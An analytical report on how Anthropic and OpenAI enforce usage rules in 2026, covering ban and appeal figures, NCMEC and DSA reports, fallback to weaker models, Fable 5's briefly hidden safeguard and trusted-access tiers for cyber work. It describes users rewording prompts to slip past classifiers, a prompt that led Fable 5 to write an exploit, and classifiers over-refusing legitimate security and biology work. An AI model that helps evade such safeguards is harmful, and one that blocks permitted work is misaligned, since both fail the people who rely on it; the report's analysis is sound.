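At least one change in early 2026 led to mistaken bans. In January, Anthropic blocked outside tools that ran on consumer subscriptions by posing as Claude Code, its programming assistant. It acknowledged banning some accounts by mistake and said it was reversing those bans. The number of accounts is unknown, so these bans could explain a little or a lot of the rise in reversals.

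The higher reversal rate could mean that bans became less accurate, that reviewers became more generous, or that Anthropic found one faulty rule and reinstated everyone it affected. Timing may also matter, because a reversal in one period can result from an appeal in the previous one. The rate is a good reason to ask Anthropic what happened, but it does not show that the average ban became less reliable.

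Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in early 2026, so reviewing them carefully would take a lot of staff time. At ten minutes each, they would need about 46 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week. On its help page about appeals, Anthropic says replies are taking longer than normal because of a recent launch and an increase in email.

### Child-safety reports

Companies also publish how often they report child sexual abuse material to NCMEC. These figures are more specific than ban totals because they concern one kind of harm. Anthropic reported 421 pieces of content in late 2024, 613 in early 2025 and 5,005 in late 2025. For early 2026 it gives a total of 15,079 reports, in these categories:

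| Category | Reports, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Matches with known images | 12,614 |
| New material found by a classifier | 2,018 |
| Other child exploitation, such as grooming or trafficking | 193 |

The categories add up to 14,825, 254 short of the total, so they are not a full breakdown. Anthropic also switched from counting pieces of content to counting reports, which makes 2026 hard to compare with earlier periods.

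Matching finds only catalogued images, but a match requires little further judgement. A classifier can also flag an image that no one has catalogued or that an AI system has just generated. It can therefore help find new victims, but it can also wrongly flag an innocent picture as abuse.

Classifiers and hash matching can support each other. OpenAI uses a classifier from Thorn, a child-protection organisation, to look for new child sexual abuse material in uploads. It also matches uploads against known images from Thorn's library and its own child safety team. Once the team has confirmed a new image, software can recognise later copies by their hashes.

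Some of the growth in Anthropic's reports probably comes from better detection. Anthropic (2025) mentioned only hash matching for early 2025, but added classifiers for the next period. Classifiers can't explain all of the growth, because known images, which hash matching detects, accounted for 12,614 reports on their own in early 2026. More users, more uploads or a larger database of hashes could each have raised that number.

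OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026, more than eight times Anthropic's number. These totals are a poor guide to how common the problem is on each service, because the companies' products and user numbers differ and OpenAI's policy is to report requests for such material as well as uploads. In an earlier account of its reporting, OpenAI also said that it may send several reports about the same user or image, and that follow-up reports count towards the total.

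The growth in OpenAI's child exploitation reporting depends on whether one counts reports or pieces of content. In the first half of 2024, OpenAI sent 947 reports about 3,252 pieces of content, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, a summary of an Ars Technica article. A year later it sent 75,027 reports about 74,559 pieces. The number of reports rose 79-fold, but the amount of content rose only 23-fold, because the average report went from covering more than three pieces to about one.

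### Reports under the EU's Digital Services Act

Providers publish further figures under the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law that requires online intermediaries to report how they moderate content. It is unsettled how far the law covers chatbots. A European Commission spokesman said that language models could fall under it but that officials would have to judge this case by case, according to PYMNTS, a business news site.

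Anthropic's first report under the law covers May to December 2025. Its data include only the parts of Claude.ai, the service for people who use Claude directly, that fall under the law, and they exclude the API. For the parts covered, Anthropic describes how it looks for violations itself, accepts reports from users and acts against accounts. It also has an outside search provider block links to illegal material. Anthropic describes Claude's trained behaviour as a protection that extends beyond the law's scope, and says the EU's template does not always suit a service like Claude.ai.

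OpenAI's report has a wider scope. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT, ChatGPT's search function, the catalogue of customised chatbots called GPTs, the developer forum and the video generator Sora 1. Comparing the two companies' EU totals would therefore mostly mean comparing different products.

OpenAI's counting methods make its figures harder to interpret. If it removes an item and closes the account behind it, it records two actions. It also counts warnings as suspensions, so the suspension total may include people who never lost access. For response times in a broad category of harm, OpenAI reports the median of the subcategories' medians, regardless of how many reports each contains. If it handled 1,000 reports of one kind in a median of one hour and two reports of another kind in a median of 99 hours, the combined figure would be 50 hours.

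OpenAI received no orders from EU governments under the law's reporting rules in 2025, so its moderation in the EU followed either outside reports or its own detection. It counts everything it detected itself as "own-initiative" moderation, which it says includes both proactive and reactive measures. Readers therefore can't tell from that category how much harm OpenAI stopped before delivery.

In a private chat, user reports are mostly complaints about the model. In *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), OpenAI promises to review reports as quickly as possible and to tell the sender, "as appropriate", whether it took action.

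*OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a September 2025 test of OpenAI's reporting form by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, had one conversation with ChatGPT about self-harm and suicide and another about eating disorders, and reported harmful answers. OpenAI did not respond to 19 of the 20 reports. The test used one account and two conversations, and a company can review a report without replying, but a user who gets no reply cannot tell whether anyone read the report.

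Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI gives no worldwide totals for bans, appeals or reversals on its main transparency page. Google and Microsoft do not seem to publish them for their chatbots, Gemini and Copilot, either. Google publishes the number of reports it sends to NCMEC but, according to Briefly's summary, does not specify how many involve AI. Anthropic's high ban total therefore stands out partly because Anthropic publishes it. There is no basis for ranking the four companies by how strictly or accurately they ban people.

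### Unexplained bans and slow appeals

The companies describe their appeals in terms that leave them a lot of discretion. OpenAI "may notify" users of the details and reasons for a decision, and "may reassess" it if they write in. It says it will reverse the action if the appeal succeeds, but warns that misusing the complaints process can itself lead to action. Anthropic lets banned users appeal through a form and says its safeguards team will investigate further, but sets no deadline for a reply. Its Usage Policy allows warnings but does not require one before a ban.

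Users' complaints are mainly about these gaps. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, posted on the programmers' forum Hacker News in April 2026, alpinisme described how about 70 people at an agricultural technology company woke up to emails suspending their Claude accounts. Each email offered an individual appeal, so alpinisme first searched their own recent activity for a cause. Colleagues then discovered that the whole organisation had lost access and that its administrators had received no warning. They filled in the form and were still waiting for an answer a day or more later.

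This account gives only one side, and Anthropic may have had a good reason that it could not share. Even so, the way the company received the news made the problem harder to solve, because an employee can't explain a colleague's conduct and 70 separate appeals about one decision waste everyone's time. According to Anthropic's help pages, members of a paused organisation can now request a review of the organisation itself.

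Uncertainty about the rules adds to the problem. In February 2026, some paying customers feared that Anthropic had forbidden them to use its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents, with their subscriptions. An Anthropic employee attributed the confusion to a clean-up of the documentation and said nothing was changing. They said subscriptions covered personal use of the toolkit, but anyone building a business on it should pay for the API. PiunikaWeb (2026), which reported the exchange, also found paying users who said they had lost their accounts, including one who had just renewed for a year.

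No AI Lockout, a campaign site, argues that a public post can sometimes force a company to look at a case again, while ordinary users have only "a form and silence". It calls for every appeal to bring a real review, a real reason and a way to regain access. The site attracts people who feel wronged, so it can't show how common bad bans are. But Anthropic reversed about 230 bans a day in early 2026, by its own figures, so successful appeals are not isolated cases.

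The argument against giving full reasons for a ban is that attackers could learn exactly which message led to it and avoid the same mistake with the next account. This is a strong argument when the user is a suspected weapon builder, but a weak one when the user is a customer in an unsupported country or a developer with the wrong kind of subscription. A provider could explain those bans in detail without revealing anything about its classifiers.

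### The rule against abusing Claude

A company can also widen its grounds for enforcement without changing how it reports them. In October 2026, Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced changes to take effect on 12 November. Most clarified existing rules, for example by gathering scattered restrictions on fake accounts and propaganda networks into one section. But Anthropic also added a prohibition on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models".

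Unlike this rule, the ones around it concern harm to people or animals, such as bullying and self-harm. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, meaning that its interests matter for their own sake. Goa (2026) points out in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, and Pope Leo XIV have both publicly rejected the idea that AI could be conscious.

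Anthropic intends the rule only for extreme cases in which someone is repeatedly cruel for no apparent purpose. It exempts ordinary frustration, disagreement, dark fiction and research on the model. These exemptions are sensible but hard to automate, because a classifier can recognise a stream of insults, but the insults might come from a bored user, a novelist or a researcher testing how the model reacts. Kimmins (2026) notes in *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot* that Anthropic has not made clear how it will tell frustration from gratuitous cruelty.

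Press reports differed on the penalty. According to Kimmins's headline, Anthropic is banning users, while Sood (2026) notes in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that the wording does not explicitly mention bans. The rule names no penalty, but it is one of the standards that apply to every user, and the policy's general enforcement clause lets Anthropic suspend or terminate access for any suspected violation. A ban is therefore possible, although an Anthropic employee said that Claude's ability to end a conversation would remain the main way to enforce the rule.

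If Anthropic keeps to that, most people who break the rule will have their conversation ended and can start another immediately. Those cases will not appear in the ban totals, and Goa reports that Anthropic has published no figures on how often Claude ends a chat. Any account bans under the new rule would be included in a half-yearly total of millions, and readers could not count them separately unless Anthropic starts to publish the grounds for bans.

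## What happens when flagged requests go to a weaker model

Falling back to a weaker model gives innocent users an answer instead of a refusal, and it denies possible attackers the strongest model's capabilities. But fallback prevents harm only if attackers can't do the same damage with the weaker model, and it gives some customers a model they did not choose. OpenAI used fallback for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and Anthropic used it for Claude Fable 5 in June.

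### Codex requests sent to GPT-5.2

Codex is OpenAI's programming assistant. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (5 February 2026) describes GPT-5.3-Codex as the most capable model for programming to date. The model was also the first that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, which requires extra safeguards at that level. OpenAI trained it to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials. The company also used classifiers to detect signs of suspicious activity and routed high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at hacking.

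OpenAI warned in *Cyber Safety*, a guide for Codex users, that its classifiers could flag legitimate security work or anything that resembled it. Penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, use the same techniques as criminals, as do people who scan large networks or analyse malware. OpenAI expected the rerouting to affect "a very small portion of traffic".

*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes two levels of rerouting. When the classifier flags a request, OpenAI reroutes only that request to GPT-5.2. After repeated flags, OpenAI can reroute every request from the account until the user joins its trusted access programme or the restriction ends.

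Account-level fallback is much harsher on innocent users. In the earlier example, a user sends 1,000 harmless requests to a classifier with a 0.1% false positive rate. With request-level fallback, the user would get about one weaker answer. If three flags rerouted the whole account, 8% of such users would lose GPT-5.3-Codex for all their work. The argument for account-level fallback is that an attacker can divide a project into pieces, and request-level fallback lets the stronger model answer every piece the classifier misses. OpenAI nevertheless planned to move to request-level checks in most cases because it recognised that trusted access would not suit everyone.

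OpenAI meant to tell users about the switch, but it introduced the safeguard before all its notices were ready. At first, only the latest test version of Codex's command-line tool displayed a message, and OpenAI promised the same for its other Codex apps within days. API logs also showed the name of the model that had answered. In *Ask HN* (2026), a Hacker News post, a subscriber reported noticing on 12 February that Codex had become slower and felt different. They turned on detailed logging, which listed GPT-5.2 as the model behind a finished answer.

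A software bug may have caused some of the flags that month. Hacker News commenter connorshinn wrote that a bug had wrongly flagged some users for cyber abuse, that OpenAI seemed to have fixed it, and that most people needed to do nothing to keep using the model. The commenter didn't say how many people were affected, and a forum comment is weak evidence for either the cause or the scale.

Complaints continued after February. In July, Vaughan (2026) listed reports from Codex users who had triggered the classifiers with ordinary work such as system administration, internal documentation and maintenance of code on their own computers. One user called the Codex app "operationally unusable" for defensive security with GPT-5.6. People who have no trouble rarely file reports, so we can't tell from the list how often Codex flags harmless work. But the mistakes seem to fall mostly on security staff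 and infrastructure engineers, who use hacking terms every day.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says the API responds to suspicious use of the company's newer cyber-capable models with an error that names the cyber policy. A customer's software can recognise the error immediately, but an innocent user who triggers it gets no answer.

### Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 together with Claude Mythos 5. Both are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When one of these classifiers flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened.

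According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's own apps automatically switched models when a request was flagged and displayed a notice. The API blocked the request and returned a reason, and developers had to opt in to have Opus 4.8 answer. Anthropic also tells developers which classifier caused the block, so they can distinguish it from a refusal by the model itself.

Anthropic made the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose, much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives two reasons. Requests that look only slightly suspicious are occasionally dangerous, so a wider margin lets fewer harmful requests through. A wider margin also limits what small jailbreaks achieve, because an attacker who gets just past the classifier's boundary reaches only the harmless requests inside the margin and has to push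 much further to reach anything dangerous.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Spyware, software that wipes computers, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, moving between machines on a network, finding flaws that other models would miss | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
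| Low-risk dual use | Testing encryption protocols, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Installing security updates, responding to an attack, reverse engineering malware | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

The safety margin covers much of the third row and some of the fourth. The boundary also depends partly on competitors, because Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding only the vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find. As those models improve, the same request can move from the second row to the third.

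These categories are hard to apply consistently. Anthropic lists reverse engineering of malware as benign, but says its cyber classifiers block tasks like those in ProgramBench, in which a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled form. It therefore published no ProgramBench score for Fable 5.

ExploitBench tests whether a model can exploit flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome. Fable 5's cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. In a test where flagged requests got no answer, Anthropic found that Fable 5 made no progress on its hacking tasks. Nobody tried to evade the classifiers in that test, so it measures how well they detect hacking requests in general, not how well they withstand a skilled attacker.

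Anthropic's first boundary in biology was much cruder and blocked almost every question. It argued that researchers often need dangerous material to do useful work. Live vaccine developers have to grow the pathogen, for example, and scientists developing the blood pressure drug captopril isolated toxic parts of snake venom. A classifier that could separate such work from weapons research would have taken weeks or months longer to build. In the meantime, Anthropic released the model to everyone else and let Opus answer the biologists.

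### Under 5% of sessions and 0.05% of requests

At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Another figure in circulation, 0.05% of requests, comes from Cunningham and colleagues' earlier test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and measures something different. A third figure, 0.03%, is for a safeguard that Anthropic soon replaced.

| Figure | Unit | Safeguard |
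|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Sessions with at least one fallback | Fable 5's classifiers at launch |
| 0.05% | Requests flagged | Weapons classifiers in a month-long trial on Sonnet 4.5 |
| About 0.03% | Share of traffic, estimated in advance | Fable 5's first safeguard on AI development |

Measuring flags per session instead of per request can make the rate much higher. If a classifier flags 0.05% of requests independently, a session of 10 requests has a 0.5% chance of at least one flag, and a session of 100 requests has a 4.9% chance. Programming assistants can easily send 100 requests in a session. Fable 5's classifiers also covered far more subjects and had a wider safety margin, so a higher rate was to be expected even for short conversations.

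None of the three figures is a false positive rate, because a fallback may be correct. An average across all sessions is also a poor guide to how often any particular user will see a fallback. Someone who writes marketing copy might never see one, while a microbiologist in June 2026 would have seen one in nearly every conversation.

### The hidden safeguard on AI development

As described earlier, Fable 5 launched with a hidden safeguard that weakened its help with building frontier models instead of switching to Opus 4.8.

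The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reproduces the original passage from the system card. Anthropic said it would limit the model through three methods:

- changing the user's prompt
- adding steering vectors, which push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction
- applying a small amount of extra fine-tuning

It estimated that these measures would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

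In the revised card, Anthropic confirms that the first version changed the model's capabilities while it was running. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, which Anthropic also monitored as a possible sign of distress. It says the version it launched did not increase those signs. The prototypes show that it is hard to weaken a model in one subject without affecting anything else.

Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally powerful systems without equally strong safeguards. It aimed to catch work such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train very large models. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but the developers it worried about most were the most willing to break them. The safeguard also served Anthropic's commercial interests by making Fable 5 less useful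 to rivals.

Anthropic hid the safeguard so that it could target fewer requests and release the safeguard sooner. An open fallback, like a refusal, lets attackers keep rewording a request until it gets through, so the provider has to block a wider range of requests. A hidden safeguard gives attackers less feedback to work from.

Fortune (2026) reported on 10 June that critics objected that a tool should either do what the user asks or say that it won't. Anthropic changed the policy within two days of the launch. In a statement to WIRED, quoted by Willison, it said it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. Flagged requests about frontier AI development would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and the API would give a reason for refusing them. Anthropic recorded the change in the system card's revision notes on 11 June. It also warned that the visible version would block more harmless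 requests while the company improved the classifiers.

thezvi thinks that this cost is worth paying. If the hidden safeguard affects 0.03% of requests but 3% of requests come from people who worry about it, the worry does more damage than the safeguard. Every odd answer about machine learning becomes suspect. He would accept ten times as many interventions if users could see them, since the worst result is an answer from Opus 4.8.

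He also raises the argument, in Anthropic's defense, that every AI company trains its models to hold back on some subjects in ways users can't see. But training affects the model everyone uses, so an outside tester can measure the result. The hidden safeguard switched on only for selected requests, so a tester who found Fable 5 excellent at programming could not assume that a chip designer would get equally good help.

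Some users responded to the visible version by changing their vocabulary. One researcher claimed that Fable 5 would help with their work if they mentioned safety every few words and never wrote "improve". Another had removed all mention of adversaries. thezvi suspects that these people were mostly joking, but anyone who can see when a fallback happens can use the same method.

### Suspension and a stricter cyber classifier

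On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to keep foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. It could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including the trusted partners. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a "fragile truce" between the company and the Trump administration.

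The government had acted after learning of a report from researchers at Amazon. They had prompted Fable 5 in a way that got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models on the same material. Less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit could reproduce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

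If those tests are right, the Amazon method gave attackers only what they could get elsewhere, and it would rate CJS-0 on the severity scale that Anthropic later drafted. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but outsiders could check it because most of the models Anthropic named were publicly available.

Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not give a rate. The classifier therefore inconvenienced programmers while, by Anthropic's own account, removing little danger. It did help satisfy the government and bring the model back.

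### The biology update and later versions

Anthropic made the biology safeguards less strict in August. It rewrote the classifier's constitution with much more detail about harmless uses, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

That figure is the reduction in all biology fallbacks, correct or mistaken. Most of the drop must have come from harmless questions, because people who ask about blood tests or homework far outnumber people who want to build weapons. Anthropic attributes the improvement to a classifier that separates harmless questions from dual-use ones more accurately. It says it checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful requests and on dual-use research, but it gives no detection rate. Without detection rates from before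 and after the change, outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from better accuracy and how much from a looser boundary.

The effect on the overall fallback rate depends on how many fallbacks concerned biology. If half of the affected sessions were flagged only for biology, an 85% cut in biology fallbacks would lower the share of sessions with a fallback from 5% to about 2.9%. Professional biologists benefited much less than patients and students. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, now to the newer Opus 5, and Anthropic advised against using Fable 5 for drug development.

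Restrictions on cybersecurity requests changed more slowly. Fable 5.1 kept the same blocks on risky dual-use work, but Anthropic designed it to allow some vulnerability discovery, as Opus 5 does. Anthropic's autumn help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, still tells users to expect high fallback rates on routine security tasks.

According to the help page, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier chats, so a user can trigger a fallback without typing anything suspicious. After a fallback, the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. The original request may trigger the classifier again if it is still in the conversation. Users can turn off the automatic switch. A flag then pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message or send it to another model.

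A wrong flag can also cost money. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and AI development classifiers stop before any answer appears, but not for those its cyber classifier stops at that point. It says that charging disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that it charges in those three categories because their false positive rates were lowest. Anthropic bills Opus's answer separately, at Opus's rate.

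Anthropic kept the basic arrangement for Fable 5.2. According to its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, many cybersecurity and biology queries still go to less capable models when safeguards flag them.

### Benchmarks that mix two models

Fallback makes it harder to measure what a model can do. A tester who asks Fable 5 a hundred questions may get ninety answers from Fable 5 and ten from Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how independent testers handled this before the June suspension. Most used the API, where they could count a blocked question as a failure or let Opus 4.8 try it. Some used Claude Code, which switched models automatically and recorded the switch in a separate log, so they had to search the logs to see which model had done what.

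Vals AI, a company that tests models on practical tasks, published Fable 5's scores both with Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions and with those questions counted as failures. The score on Vals AI's overall index barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and from second place to 94th. The 38-point difference comes from blocked questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so the classifiers must have blocked more than a third of the test. These are exam questions, so nearly all of those blocks were presumably mistakes or part of the safety margin.

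Neither the 94th place nor the blended score of 93.18% is a fair measure of Fable 5's knowledge of science. More than a third of the blended score came from Opus 4.8's answers. That score is still useful to customers who want to know how well the service performs, but researchers studying how fast models are improving need the score of the model alone. Anthropic could supply that only by testing Mythos 5, which scored 94.1%.

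Anthropic's own results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, give an idea of what users lose:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5, without the safeguards | 88.0% |
| Fable 5, with fallback | 84.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 82.7% |

The classifiers sent 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts to Opus 4.8 partway through. If those attempts had lost only the stronger model's average advantage, Fable 5 would have scored about 86.9%. It actually scored 3.7 points below Mythos 5, losing 70% of that model's 5.3-point lead over Opus 4.8. The classifiers may have switched models on the tasks where the stronger model helped most, or Opus 4.8 may have done poorly when continuing unfinished work. With 445 attempts per model, chance could also explain much of the difference. On SWE-bench Pro, which consists of ordinary software repairs, the safeguards lowered the score by only 0.3 points.

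Testers also have to decide which tasks to compare. The safeguards blocked Fable 5 on about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8 and 23.8% for GPT-5.5 on the same tasks. When testers included tasks that Opus 4.8 had partly or wholly done, Fable 5 scored 22.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 24.0%. GPT-5.5 scored higher in both comparisons, but the first covers a narrower range of tasks because it leaves out the science tasks that the classifiers blocked.

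The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, did not run its verified test on Fable 5 because it did not want to hand over its secret questions. Anthropic required all Fable 5 users to let it keep their data for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

All these scores also go out of date when the provider changes a classifier. Anthropic tightened its cyber safeguards in July and loosened the biology ones in August. A tester who repeated the questions in September could have got a different score from the same underlying model. Results on a moderated service should therefore include the date of the test, the number of fallbacks and the rule for scoring them.

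### Choosing between refusal, open fallback and hidden degradation

The three responses differ in what they give to attackers, innocent users and testers:

| Response | Attacker | Innocent user | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Gets no answer, but learns what triggers the block | Gets no answer, and knows it | Can count the missing answers |
| Open fallback | Gets the weaker model's help and learns what triggers the switch | Gets the weaker model's help, and knows it | Can separate the two models' answers |
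| Hidden degradation | Gets weakened help and learns less about the trigger | Gets weakened help without knowing it | Cannot tell which answers to trust |

Sending a flagged request to a weaker model is only as safe as that model. Falling back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 makes sense for advanced hacking if Opus 4.8 can't do what Fable 5 can. If Opus 4.8 could also turn the request into a weapon, switching models doesn't help, and Anthropic relies on Opus 4.8's own safeguards, which may block the request again. A provider that uses fallback for doubtful requests therefore still needs to refuse the worst ones.

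A wide safety margin is much easier to justify when doubtful requests go to a weaker model instead of being blocked. In the earlier example of the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, blocking did more good than harm only if the average misuse did more than about 56 times as much harm as the average legitimate use did good. If the weaker model's answer keeps 80% of the value for an innocent user, the loss is a fifth as large and the required ratio falls to about 11. If the weaker model also enables half of the harm, fallback prevents only half as much harm as blocking, and the ratio rises to about 22.

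Hidden degradation improves safety by denying attackers quick feedback. This advantage is probably smaller than it seems, because a well-funded AI developer could test the model on problems with known answers and notice when its performance dropped. Ordinary researchers have less time and money for such checks, so those flagged by mistake might be the least able to detect that they were getting worse answers.

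The safeguard could also have misled researchers, even though it affected only 0.03% of requests. That share is too small to change a general benchmark much, but the safeguard targeted a single field, so it could have affected nearly every question in a test of whether AI can speed up AI development. Researchers and governments use such tests to judge how fast AI is advancing, and a hidden safeguard could have made Fable 5 look weaker than it was.

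Open fallback is the best default of the three for requests that are probably harmless, as long as the notice works everywhere from the first day. OpenAI's February launch did not meet that condition. A refusal with a clear reason is better for automated software, which may depend on getting the same model every time. Both companies' APIs now refuse flagged requests by default instead of switching models. Hidden degradation requires every user to trust the provider for a modest gain against a few attackers, and Anthropic abandoned it within two days.

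Even a well-run fallback does little for people whose work falls entirely within the safety margin. A virologist who pays for Fable 5, for example, would get answers from Opus 5 to nearly every question. A better classifier can help only up to a point, because a legitimate virology request may be worded exactly like a dangerous one. The provider can then tell them apart only by checking who the user is.

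## Verified users, fake accounts and copied models

A provider that knows who its users are can treat the same request differently depending on who sends it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request whose sender might want to fix the flaws or exploit them.

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and started Trusted Access for Cyber, a pilot for people whose security work its classifiers might interrupt. Researchers who needed an even more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only group. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in API credits for teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. It expected other providers to release models with similar hacking capabilities soon, including some open-weight ones, and wanted defenders to benefit first.

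### What each tier unlocks

With GPT-5.5, the programme had three levels. Everyone got the standard safeguards, classifiers blocked verified defenders less often, and a small group that protects critical infrastructure could use GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* illustrates the levels with a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. When an ordinary user asked for a working exploit, the service blocked the request or offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber complied with a further request to run the exploit against a live website.

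Identity checks are little help with that last request, because a passport shows who the user is but not who owns the website. OpenAI acknowledged that wider access would require more confidence about which systems users are targeting and whether they have permission. For now, members must agree to test only systems they own or are authorised to test.

On 10 August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Many defenders had been experiencing high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Blue removed the system-level blocks on cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.6 Sol but left the model's own trained refusals in place. Red added models that OpenAI had trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares them on requests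 for advanced attack techniques, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login:

| Model and access | Share of advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference here, so the model's trained refusals must have stopped nearly all of these requests even without the outer blocks. OpenAI published no comparable figures for the work Blue is meant for, such as analysing malware or responding to a break-in.

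The completion rate measures how readily a model responds. Red members gained access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which responded far more readily than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two models were much closer in skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at turning known flaws into working exploits on one test, while GPT-5.6 Sol did better on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities and on ExploitBench within the standard limit of 300 turns.

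OpenAI has since kept looser access to its strongest models mostly for Red members. In September, it planned to open Astra's advanced cybersecurity work to Blue members after a small group of testers tried it. In late November, OpenAI still applied standard safeguards to Astra for most Blue members, who could use the less capable GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna with fewer refusals. OpenAI introduced another specialised model in *GPT‑6 Cyber* on 5 November. Red members need separate approval to use it and can reach it only from approved internet addresses.

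Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. The last criterion probably favours established firms over unknown researchers, although OpenAI says a commercial contract does not guarantee approval. Members may not resell their access or build it into a product for customers.

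After an organisation is approved, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular people or projects. On newer models, the user also has to turn it on for a given request. An employee's ordinary work therefore stays under the standard safeguards.

### Account security and high-risk accounts

Verified accounts attract thieves because they have looser safeguards. OpenAI therefore requires individual Daybreak members to have a physical security key, and gave existing members until 1 October 2026 to get one. The key holds a login credential that nobody can copy to another device, so a thief who tricks a member into revealing a password still cannot log in. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, a passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager does not meet the requirement.

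These rules can also lock out honest members. Anyone who turns off the security setting can lose Daybreak access and then has to verify their identity again. Someone who loses all their sign-in methods and recovery keys may lose the whole account, because support staff cannot bypass the protection. The protection also doesn't stop members from misusing their access or lending it to someone else, so OpenAI continues to monitor verified accounts.

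OpenAI applies stricter safeguards to accounts it considers higher risk. Astra refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from these accounts, and OpenAI has expanded the context that its monitoring systems use for them, which should help reveal a project split across several conversations. OpenAI did not give its criteria for this rating in the announcement.

Two customers who pay for the same model can therefore get different answers to the same question. This is easy to defend when one of them has repeatedly tried to build malware. But a customer who was rated wrongly might never find out, because a refusal caused by the rating may look like any other.

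### Anthropic's move from invitations to tiers

Anthropic first controlled access to its Mythos models by invitation. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to more than 40 technology firms and other institutions for defensive work. Tech Brew (2026) reported that Anthropic did not plan to make that version generally available. Customers outside the project could apply for looser safeguards through Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* form, but organisations whose data Anthropic did not retain were ineligible at the time.

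In October Anthropic introduced three tiers of access that all include Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules, which resemble OpenAI's:

| Kind of work | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Malware analysis, incident response, checking reported flaws | Daybreak Blue, for individuals and organisations | Defense Access, for individuals and organisations |
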